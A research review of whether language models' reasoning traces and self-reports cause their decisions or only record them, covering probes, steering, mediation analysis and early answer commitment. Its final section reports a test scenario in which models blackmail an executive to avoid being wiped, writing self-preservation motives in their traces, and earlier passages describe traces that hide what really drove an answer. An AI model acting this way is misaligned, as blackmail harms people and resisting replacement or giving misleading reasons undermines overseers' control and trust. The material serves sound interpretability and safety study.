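# Whether an AI model's self-reports take part in its decisions or only record them

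## What it means for a report to take part in a decision

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies build chatbots and software agents on these models to answer questions, write programs and take actions. These systems also produce self-reports, which are statements about the model's own reasons, beliefs, confidence, situation or internal state. For example, a model may write out its reasoning before it answers, give a reason for something it did, rate its confidence as a percentage, or remark that its situation looks like a test.

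People treat self-reports as evidence about decisions. A security team may read an agent's written reasoning to find out what the agent is about to do, and a user may act on an answer because the model rated it 95% certain. The value of this evidence depends partly on whether the report helped produce the decision. If it did, different words would have led to a different action, so people can partly predict or influence the action by reading or changing the words. If the model reached its decision another way, the report only records the decision, accurately or not. Which of these happened is notoriously hard to settle in humans, but researchers can test it in language models by editing a model's text or altering its internal workings and then running the same case again.

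### How written text reaches a later decision

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, in which the network processes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. At every layer, the network holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

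A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. It is part of the input to the passes that produce that answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the trace as hidden computation turned into public text that later passes can reuse. Those passes can also produce the answer without using the trace.

For some tasks, the written text is almost essential. Within a single pass, information can move through only as many steps as the network has layers. A model that writes a thousand tokens gets a thousand passes in sequence, and the tokens carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested small networks on computing the combined result of a sequence of operations. With a written chain, the networks reached full accuracy at every input length. When the experimenters erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance.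 For this mechanism to work, the chain has to carry the information, but it doesn't have to be a readable or honest description of anything.

A report written after an answer cannot have affected that answer, but it stays in the text and can affect the next decision. Suppose an agent deletes a file, explains why, and then has to choose whether to restore it. The explanation came too late to affect the deletion, but it may well affect the choice about restoring the file. An agent working on a long task makes many decisions in a row, and most of its reports come after one decision and before another. Asking whether a report took part in a decision therefore makes sense only if we specify which decision we mean.

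### Four arrangements

A report, a decision and the model's internal state can be causally related in four ways. In the diagrams, an arrow from A to B means that changing A, with everything else held fixed, would change B. "State" means the model's activations as it works on the case.

A record reflects a decision, accurately or not, and has no effect on it. The plainest case is a reason given after the act.

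```
state ──► decision ──► report
```

A report takes part in a decision if changing the report would change the decision. For example, if a model multiplies two long numbers in writing and reads the product off its written work, that work takes part in its answer.

```
state ──► report ──► decision
```

A report and a decision have a shared cause when one internal state produces both. They agree, perhaps every time, but neither causes the other, even if the report comes first in the text.

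```
          ┌──► report
state ────┤
          └──► decision
```

In a mixture, the state affects the decision directly and also affects it by way of the report.

```
state ──► report ──► decision
  │                      ▲
  └──────────────────────┘
```

A report is most easily mistaken for part of a decision when it and the act share a cause, meaning that one internal state produces both. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. When they altered an internal state that encoded the choice, the choice flipped in many cases, and the reasoning trace then often justified the new choice. This suggests a shared cause, but the flip alone doesn't establish one, because the intervention could have changed the trace, and the trace could then have changed the choice.

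A related scheme comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They sorted models by the links between instruction, trace and answer: a causal chain, where the trace takes part in the decision; a common cause; a full connection, which combines the two; and isolation, where neither the trace nor the wording of the instruction affects the answer. To test the link from trace to answer, they kept the instruction and corrupted the trace, for instance by replacing its numbers with random digits. To test the link from instruction to answer, they kept the trace and changed the instruction, for instance by adding a line in favour of a wrong answer.

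GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from that period, gave opposite results on two kinds of arithmetic. On grade-school word problems, corrupting the trace cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading line had no effect. On long additions, corrupting the trace cut accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the misleading line cut it to 22.8%. So whether a model's trace takes part in its decision can depend on the task.

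*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before they answer. Reasoning models fit the causal chain in 63% of model-and-task pairs, compared with 30% for ordinary models. Another 30% of the reasoning models' pairs fit full connection. The trace had no detectable effect in 6% of pairs for reasoning models, compared with 47% for ordinary models.

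The direction of that difference is credible, but the labels are coarser than they look because each depends on whether an effect passes a significance test. Corrupting the trace reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 7.1% of its original value on a logic dataset of 204 questions, and this pair of model and dataset was labelled isolation. The reduction was nearly the same, 8.3%, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a different logic dataset of 600 questions, but that pair was labelled an ideal causal chain. Fu and colleagues say that a model's real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. If so, the useful quantity is how much of the effect takes each path.

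### Accuracy is a separate matter

Faithfulness usually means how closely a stated explanation matches the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be faithful or have an effect, either one without the other.

Psychologists took up one half of this problem, the accuracy of self-reports, long ago. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using plausible theories about causes. On this view, even a correct explanation doesn't show that people can observe their own reasons, since a plausible theory is sometimes true. They conceded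 that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. The explanations came after the choice, so they could not have caused it, whether or not they were accurate.

Every combination occurs in language models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives an example of a report that was true but idle. A model had to find which of five runners had the highest average speed. After its first step, the measured probability of its eventual answer was already 0.97. It then wrote ten more steps, all arithmetically correct, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03. In another example from the paper, the report was both false and idle. A model settled early on the right option for a physics question, then wrote a calculation that gave 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58, but kept its answer.

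It is easy to make a false report that affects a model's answer. The word-problem traces with random digits were false, and they ruined the answers. An incomplete report can also affect the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models a hint in favour of a wrong answer and looked at traces that never mentioned the hint. Those traces still carried part of the hint's influence to the answer, although the omission would have misled a reader about why the model had answered as it did.

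Even a perfect correlation between report and decision doesn't show that the report takes part in the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on how a model screens résumés and noted that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time. The sentence has a tiny causal effect, because the text before it has already determined the outcome.

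*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests whether self-reports are accurate without testing whether they affect decisions. Four commercial models worked on a data-submission task that was impossible by design, and rated their own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. One available tool was described as resetting the model's processing state but changed nothing about the task. After models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded. Either the ratings were inaccurate, or they accurately followed an internal state that the tool's wording had shifted. Szeider leaves both explanations open, and either could be true whether or not a lower rating changed what the model did next.

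The research literature often fails to separate the two properties. Zaman and Srivastava compare several published measures of "faithfulness". One checks whether the trace mentions a hint that changed the answer, which tests what the text discloses. Another replaces the trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes, which tests the trace's causal role. The measures often disagree, as expected, because they measure different things.

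### The tests and what each can show

Timing is the cheapest test. Researchers cut a trace at several points and measure how likely the model is, at each cut, to give the answer it eventually gave. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) states the comparison compactly. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the full trace, $z_n$ its opening portion and $y$ the final answer. If the model settled the answer early and wrote the rest for show, then

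$$P(y \mid x, z_n) \approx P(y \mid x, z),$$

and if it needed the whole trace, the left side should be much smaller. For nearly all the models in that study the probability rose as more of the trace became available. Difficulty matters as well: *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found early settlement mostly on easier questions.

A flat curve is good evidence that the later text was unnecessary, but a rising curve is harder to interpret. *Ceiling of a Task* found that accuracy from a partial trace depends on how often the portion kept already states the answer. A curve can therefore rise because the answer is usually written near the end, regardless of how the model reached it.

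A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a probe by recording the activation at the last token before the reasoning trace began, averaging it over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracting the average for "no". This gives a direction $w$, and the closer a new activation points to it, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". If the probe succeeds, it shows that information about the eventual answer was present before the first word of reasoning.

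Being able to read information from a network's layers does not show that the network used it. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) examined models that solved comparison and sorting tasks without a reasoning trace. The final answer became easier to read in the deeper layers, but causal tracing, which measures how much each internal representation contributes to the correct answer, showed that layers one to seven contributed most and that this contribution faded in later layers.

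Experimenters can test the report itself by deleting, corrupting or replacing the trace, then letting the model go on to its answer. It is better to try several versions. *Understanding LLM Failures* lists four to compare with a direct answer: the model's own trace, a correct trace supplied from outside, a trace with one small error, and an irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text shows whether extra tokens alone help, while the small error shows whether the model follows the trace's particular content. A less disruptive method is resampling, in which researchers regenerate the trace many times from a chosen point and compare the outcomes with and without a given idea.

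If editing the text changes the decision, the text at that point can affect the decision. This doesn't by itself establish that the model's own text did so in the ordinary, unedited run. A null result, where the edit leaves the decision unchanged, is even weaker evidence about the text's role.

To test the state behind a report, researchers alter the activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to them:

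$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha w,$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. Ablation removes a direction or component, and a swap replaces the representation of one concept with that of another. Any large push can derail a network, so Cox and colleagues also steered along random directions of the same length at right angles to $w$. On a yes-or-no task a thoroughly confused model would switch its answer about half the time by guessing; only the excess over the random push counts as the effect of that particular state. Ablation can be just as informative. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, removing the direction for the answer that a model had settled on turned a wrong answer into a right one. That makes it hard to argue that the direction merely accompanied the error.

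Steering and ablation show that an internal state takes part in a decision. They don't show whether the report does too, because the report usually changes along with the decision. The remaining test varies the state and the report separately. Researchers first change the state, force the report to stay the same, and check whether the decision still changes. They then keep the original state, substitute the report that the changed state produced, and check again.

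### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation is the share of a cause's effect that travels through a particular intermediate step. James Robins and Sander Greenland worked out the main idea for epidemiology in 1992, and Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, gave it a general form. Write $s$ for the model's ordinary state and $s'$ for the altered one. Let $R(s)$ be the report that the model writes in state $s$, and $Y(s, r)$ the rate of some decision when the state is $s$ and the text contains report $r$. Then

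$$\text{total effect} = Y(s', R(s')) - Y(s, R(s))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(s', R(s)) - Y(s, R(s))$$

$$\text{effect through the report} = Y(s, R(s')) - Y(s, R(s)).$$

To measure the total effect on the decision, researchers alter the state and let everything else, including the report, change in response. To measure the direct effect, they alter the state but hold the report at its old value. To measure the effect through the report, they leave the state alone and insert the report that the altered state would have produced.

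These quantities are hard to measure in medicine. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so treated patients take more aspirin, which also affects the disease. Measuring the drug's direct effect would require each treated patient to take exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated, and nobody can observe the same patient both ways. But researchers can run a language model on the same question with and without steering, and paste the report from one run into the other.

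An invented example shows the arithmetic. (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a real mediation analysis of steered confidence.) Suppose a model reads a question, writes a confidence rating, and then either answers or abstains. It abstains on 40% of questions. Researchers find an internal state that corresponds to confidence and raise it, and they also control the written rating. The abstention rates are as follows.

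| | Old rating in the text | New rating in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence as before | 40% | 37% |
| Internal confidence raised | 14% | 10% |

The total effect is 10 − 40 = −30 percentage points. With the rating held at its old value, the direct effect is 14 − 40 = −26 points. The effect through the rating alone is 37 − 40 = −3 points.

The last two figures add up to −29, one point short of the total, because the rating matters slightly more once internal confidence is high. With confidence unchanged, the new rating lowers abstention by 3 points, from 40% to 37%. With confidence raised, it lowers abstention by 4 points, from 14% to 10%. Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems, where the size of each influence doesn't depend on the other. In general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change.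 Here, that indirect effect comes from restoring the old rating while confidence stays high, which raises abstention by 4 points, so the total is −26 − 4 = −30.

The spare point can go to either path. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out both ways to divide a total, which for this model give −26 and −4, or −27 and −3. Both divisions use the same names, natural direct effect and natural indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) distinguishes them with Robins and Greenland's older terms, in which a "pure" effect excludes the spare point and a "total" effect includes it. Two teams could report slightly different shares from the same data, so a percentage should be published with the formula used to calculate it.

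Some researchers measure only the total and direct effects and call the difference the mediated effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) does this for steps in an agent's run, and notes that the parts then add up to the total by definition, so their sum confirms nothing. The estimate can fail this check only if researchers measure the path through the report separately, as in the table's upper right cell.

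In the invented model, 26 or 27 of the 30 points bypass the written rating, depending on how they are counted, and the conclusion is the same either way. The rating plays a small part in the decision, but it is mostly a record of a state that takes part. Editing the number the model writes would therefore do little to make it abstain more often.

Two cautions apply to real versions of the exercise. First, different paths can have opposite effects, so a total effect near zero could hide two substantial ones. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make thrombosis more likely. Second, holding a report fixed fixes only its words. Steering still changes the activations the model computes over those words, so the direct effect includes every influence that does not depend on which words appear.

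### Where the tests mislead

The most common reason to distrust a null result is that the model may have a backup route to the same answer. A model that can add two numbers either in writing or within a single forward pass will still give the sum after someone deletes the writing, even if it ordinarily gets the sum from the writing. The two routes can also overlap internally. The features that *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identified as important had similar effects on the answer whether the model reasoned in text or answered directly. When Cox and colleagues replaced reasoning traces with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. But when they supplied a misleading trace, more than half of every model's answers flipped on one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history. Deletion tests whether the text is necessary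 and corruption tests whether it can change the answer, so the conclusion of a study that runs only one test can depend on which one it chose.

After losing a sentence from its trace, a model often writes the same thought again a few lines later, so the deletion seems to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it reappears. They call the number of removals needed before it stays away its resilience, and they measure the idea's influence only on runs where it never returns.

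Edits can fail because they are unnatural. Researchers call text on-policy if the model could have written it at that point, and off-policy if somebody wrote it by hand or took it from elsewhere. A model may disregard an off-policy sentence that does not fit what came before, so a weak effect from such an edit may reflect a clumsy insertion more than an unimportant idea.

The opposite error is to use an intervention that itself supplies the answer. If an inserted sentence contains the answer, the model can copy it, and the experiment reveals little about reasoning. Steering has a less visible version of this problem. Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the question, including the tokens where it states its answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may be a direct bias on those tokens. The invented confidence experiment would be open to the same doubt. If the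 researchers had found their "confidence" direction by comparing questions the model answered with questions on which it abstained, the direction might encode the choice to answer. Raising it would then lower abstention whether or not confidence affected the decision. It would be safer to derive the direction from whether the model's answers are correct, on questions where it cannot abstain, and to stop steering before the model writes its choice.

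## Answers settled before the written reasoning begins

The best reason to treat a reasoning trace as a record is that researchers can sometimes read a model's answer from its activations before it has written any reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) gives a small example in which Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model, was told to think step by step about a question whose answer was Canberra. A tool that translates activations into a ranked list of words put "Canberra" first at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. A model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the question mark can't contain anything from the later reasoning.

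One example doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the model goes on to use the early answer.

### Predicting the answer, then pushing it

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested both points in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, using five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Every question had two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of some objects. The researchers' probe reads the last token before the reasoning. They built it from 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others.

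Cox and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For every model, the AUC was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social judgments. It was between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on the ordering puzzles. Written reasoning also helped most on those puzzles, so they infer that the models worked out these answers while writing. But Gemma 2 9B, which had the highest AUC on the puzzles, also gained the most from writing, going from 65.4% to 89.6% correct. Apparently a model can lean toward an answer early enough for the probe to detect it and still benefit from writing out its reasoning.

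The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction on questions they had answered correctly. This flipped the answer in over half of cases and always worked better than steering by the same amount in a random direction.

GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, sorted the traces that came with flipped answers. In some, the steered model made up a premise to fit the new answer. One puzzle stated that the golfer Mel finished above Ada. The steered model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. Other traces had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 sorted traces, 47 had only made-up premises and 40 had only conclusions that didn't follow. Another 108 had both faults,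 which were more common when the steering was stronger.

The lime cases are the best evidence that the answer did not depend on the written reasoning, because the written premises still supported the old answer. The golf cases are ambiguous, because steering may have changed the premises, which the model then followed. So only about a fifth of the flips clearly happened independently of the written reasoning, and even those could have occurred because steering directly made the new answer's words more likely.

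### Choosing whether to use a tool

That experiment included no reasoning models, but Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in their study of tool use. Probes applied before the first reasoning token predicted the models' decisions with an AUC above 0.9 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

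In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the reasoning traces from before and after steering. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on one benchmark, the two models agreed on how to classify 58 changed decisions. In 53 of these, the new trace relied on something invented, such as a parameter value or a wish the user had never expressed.

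One result suggests that the written reasoning did more than justify the choice. On the same benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning switched on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning had only recorded a finished choice, removing it should have made little difference. Some of the steering probably worked through the reasoning, although the longer text also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

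### Asking for the answer early

Researchers can test the timing without a probe by interrupting the model and making it answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of a reasoning trace. They inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, added the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model wrote next. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

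The average combines tasks with very different results. The table gives the share of cases in which the forced answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, was set to high reasoning effort.

| Task in Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a set | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
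| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

For tool choice, the reasoning trace was almost always unnecessary. For maths, the answer nearly always changed during the trace, and even ignoring brief changes, only 23.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers stayed the same. The paper's title fits the top row of this table much better than the bottom one.

Even so, models often write much more than they need to reach an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. That figure probably slightly overstates the wasted text, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and return to it later.

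### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the same kind of interruption to find the sentence at which an answer settles. They cut the trace after sentence $i$, forced an answer, and recorded the probability $p_i$ of the model's top choice. The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence that raises this probability most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

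If the probability in a hypothetical trace goes from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.25, 0.91, and then 0.93, the boundary is the sentence that raises it from 0.25 to 0.91.

Every trace has a largest jump, so the boundary is only meaningful if that jump stands out. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths, it was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 often reached its boundary after 13–23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. After the boundary, the models kept hedging and rechecking, with little effect on the forced answer. Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no influence on the result. They also trained probes to detect the boundary and stop the model there, which shortened traces by up to 55% with a small loss of accuracy.

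None of this shows that the answer was settled before the reasoning began. The researchers excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the remaining traces all needed some of the writing. Before the boundary, models often held a wrong answer with some confidence and then abandoned it. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly passed through the same wrong answers, as one would expect if the models were working through the problem.

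"Epiphenomenal" is also too strong a word for the text after the boundary. The researchers changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on hard maths problems by up to five either way. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and cutting off the text after it, left 61% of answers intact. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left 95% intact, but changing 50% left only 72%. The model didn't need the later text, yet errors in it could overturn more than a quarter of its answers. Scalena and colleagues warn that this text may also have other uses, such as supporting the next turn of a conversation.

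### An index of how much passes through the trace

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, proposed a single score for the trace's role, the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They run a model on a prompt with written steps and again on one without them. At a given layer, they overwrite the activations at the positions of the steps with activations from the other run, and measure how far the log-probability of a chosen answer falls. This is $\Delta_{\text{steps}}$. They then do the same to an equal number of random positions elsewhere in the prompt, which gives $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Apart from safeguards for very small values, the index is

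$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{steps}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{steps}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}.$$

If overwriting the steps lowered the log-probability by 3 and the control lowered it by 1, the index would be 2/4, or 0.5. An index of 0 means the steps mattered no more than random text.

On ten questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the index stayed below 0.01. On 20 grade-school maths problems it ranged from 0 to 0.87 and tended to be higher for problems that took more calculation. This appears to confirm that models bypass their reasoning on factual questions and use it on maths.

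The experiments are too preliminary to support this. In the TruthfulQA prompts, an answer directly followed "Let's think step by step", so there was no reasoning for the model to bypass. The maths prompts did contain steps, but the model was DialoGPT-large, an old Microsoft system for casual conversation. On one problem that scored as a complete bypass, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 40,000 when it saw only the question, which makes it hard to believe that it had worked out the answer without the written steps.

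The index can also miss real effects. If the network has already copied information from the steps to other positions, overwriting the steps at a later layer does nothing. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may therefore not mean the network bypassed the steps.

### Problems that need written steps

The clearest evidence that answers are not settled early comes from arithmetic. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., Findings of EACL 2026) tested nine models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", training a separate probe for every layer and position in the text. Before the written reasoning began, the best probe identified the final digit in only 18–26% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing. During the reasoning, the figure rose to 93–100%, and the answer usually became readable only just before the model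 wrote it.

Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one problem into another that had a different answer. Copying them over the written steps could switch the final answer to that of the first problem, but copying them over the question had little effect. So the models used what they computed while processing the steps, which shows that a trace can take part in an answer in the full sense. However, the problems were artificial, and worked examples had taught the models exactly how to lay out their reasoning.

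This doesn't contradict the findings of Cox and colleagues. A model can judge a sentence about sport from stored knowledge, without intermediate results. Their probe did worst on the ordering puzzles, which do need such results. Grade-school word problems fit the same pattern. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of these problems and found that fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step.

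Question difficulty seems to explain most of the disagreement between studies. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted reasoning traces 28,584 times and let the models continue from them. The models still answered easy questions correctly, but on hard ones they followed the corrupted trace to a wrong answer. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the study's statistical model explained, and the type of corruption for 0.8%. Difficulty here is relative to the model, so a weak model may need a trace for a question that a strong one can answer without it.

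Much larger models show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, which studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, ending the reasoning once a probe could confidently predict the answer cut token use by up to 80% on a general-knowledge exam but only 30% on graduate-level science questions, at similar accuracy. Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted sharply, so they weren't merely performative. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, but they had already removed the questions their models could answer without reasoning, which would hide much of difficulty's effect.

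Models don't always settle early on an action either. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that could act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of its reasoning trace, probes predicted the decision barely better than a baseline that used only the text, with an AUC of 0.64–0.68 against 0.63. The AUC reached 0.976 at the end of the trace, but the probe may have been detecting what the model had just written.

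### An early leaning can still be overturned

Written reasoning can determine a model's answer even when a probe can predict that answer before the reasoning begins. Suppose the reasoning always determines the answer, and it supports the model's early leaning in 97% of cases. A probe that detected the leaning would then predict the answer with 97% accuracy.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make misleading reasoning traces through small edits to the originals. These traces flipped over half of every model's answers on anachronisms but only 10–38% on social judgments. The probe was almost perfect on both tasks, so its score is a very poor measure of how firmly a model holds its early answer.

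An answer that a probe can detect before the reasoning begins may still be hard to change by steering. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe still had an AUC above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along its direction worked no better than steering in a random direction. They suggest that training in long reasoning makes a model's answer depend more on the trace, though their steering method may suit that model badly. In the tool-use study, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in somewhat over 80% of cases, and changed during the reasoning in the rest.

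Another problem, described in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), is that a probe placed partway through a trace may detect the option the model is about to mention, whether or not the model will choose it. The remedy is to train a second probe to predict the next mention and compare the two. In Qwen3-8B, a strong signal for the final answer was present before the model had written any option, so this problem doesn't explain every early reading.

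Models often lean toward an answer before they write any reasoning when they can answer the question without it. The steering results make it likely that these leanings influence the answer. But both steering studies continued steering the model while it wrote, so they can't show how much of that influence would have remained if the written reasoning had supported a different answer.

### Whether the text is reasoning at all

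In *Position* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a computer scientist, asks researchers, along with Valmeekam and other colleagues, to stop describing the tokens a model produces before its answer as "reasoning" or "thinking". They argue that these words mislead both users and researchers by suggesting that the tokens are human-like steps and show how the model works.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Kambhampati compares a model's reasoning tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory. Kambhampati hypothesizes that the model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, and that the extra text makes a good answer easier to retrieve whether or not the text describes a valid argument. When Kambhampati's group replaced correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones on a formal reasoning task, performance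 didn't fall. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes substitute for a readable trace.

This differs from the claim that traces are records. If Kambhampati is right, the tokens help produce the answer, but their meaning may not matter.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who rejects this kind of scepticism, told Quanta that well-known negative results from Apple came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would". In May 2026 that model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Kambhampati accepts the achievement and disputes only the explanation, so the success doesn't settle the matter. The published account of the model's reasoning doesn't settle it either, because it is a rewritten summary. OpenAI hasn't released the raw trace, so outsiders can't edit it and see what changes.

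The experiments on open models provide a better reply than Bubeck's. Changing a few numbers or reversing a premise in the trace often changes the answer, and a reversed premise often produces the answer it implies. Such edits would rarely matter if almost any related text worked as well. Kambhampati's warning against reading a trace as a transcript of the computation still stands, but on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, the content of the trace usually matters.

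## Reasons a model gives for blackmail

When a model chooses how to act, its reasoning trace often contains motives as well as steps. In one widely used test scenario, a company's AI assistant reads emails showing that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe and replace it at 5 p.m. The emails also reveal that Johnson is hiding an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe.

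Before blackmailing someone, a model may write a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Most readers would take this as the reason for the blackmail. If they are right, the model should blackmail less often when it doesn't write such a sentence.

### Taking a reason out of the trace

Macar and colleagues tested this on four open reasoning models, two from the Qwen family and one each from DeepSeek and Nvidia. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail. From each sentence of a trace, they had the model write 100 new continuations. A language model sorted the final responses into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as self-preservation, finding leverage or making a plan. No label covered remarks that the scenario looked like a test, and those remarks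 may have an effect of their own.

Let $S_i$ be the sentence under study and $T_i$ the sentence that the model writes in its place. The basic measure compares the outcomes when $S_i$ stays, $A_{S_i}$, with the outcomes when the model writes something different in meaning, $A'_{S_i}$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \middle\|\ p(A_{S_i})\right].$$

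The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and a model blackmails in half of its runs when the sentence stays. The sentence's importance is 0.19 if removing it cuts blackmail to 20%, and 0.002 if removing it cuts blackmail to 47%.

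By this measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important, but it doesn't allow for ideas that return later in the trace.

To measure resilience, the number of removals before an idea stays away, Macar and colleagues search each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is close enough, they resample from there and start another round. Their corrected measure of importance requires the idea to stay absent:

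$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \middle\|\ p(A_{S_i})\right].$$

Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category in all four models. Their corrected importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, that would change the blackmail rate by two to four percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance for any single sentence with 100 runs a side. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Johnson and threaten exposure, scored higher. When Macar and colleagues added self-preservation sentences to traces, the blackmail rate barely changed. They suggest these sentences work more like rationalisations than causes.

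If anything, the method should have overstated the effect of these sentences. The self-preservation category included plans that emphasized survival, as the labelling instructions required, and it still scored close to zero.

The higher score for planning sentences is weaker evidence that they affect the decision. A model usually writes a plan to threaten Johnson before it does so. Discarding every run that contains such a plan therefore discards most of the runs that end in blackmail, and the remaining runs would show less blackmail even if the plan only recorded a choice the model had already made.

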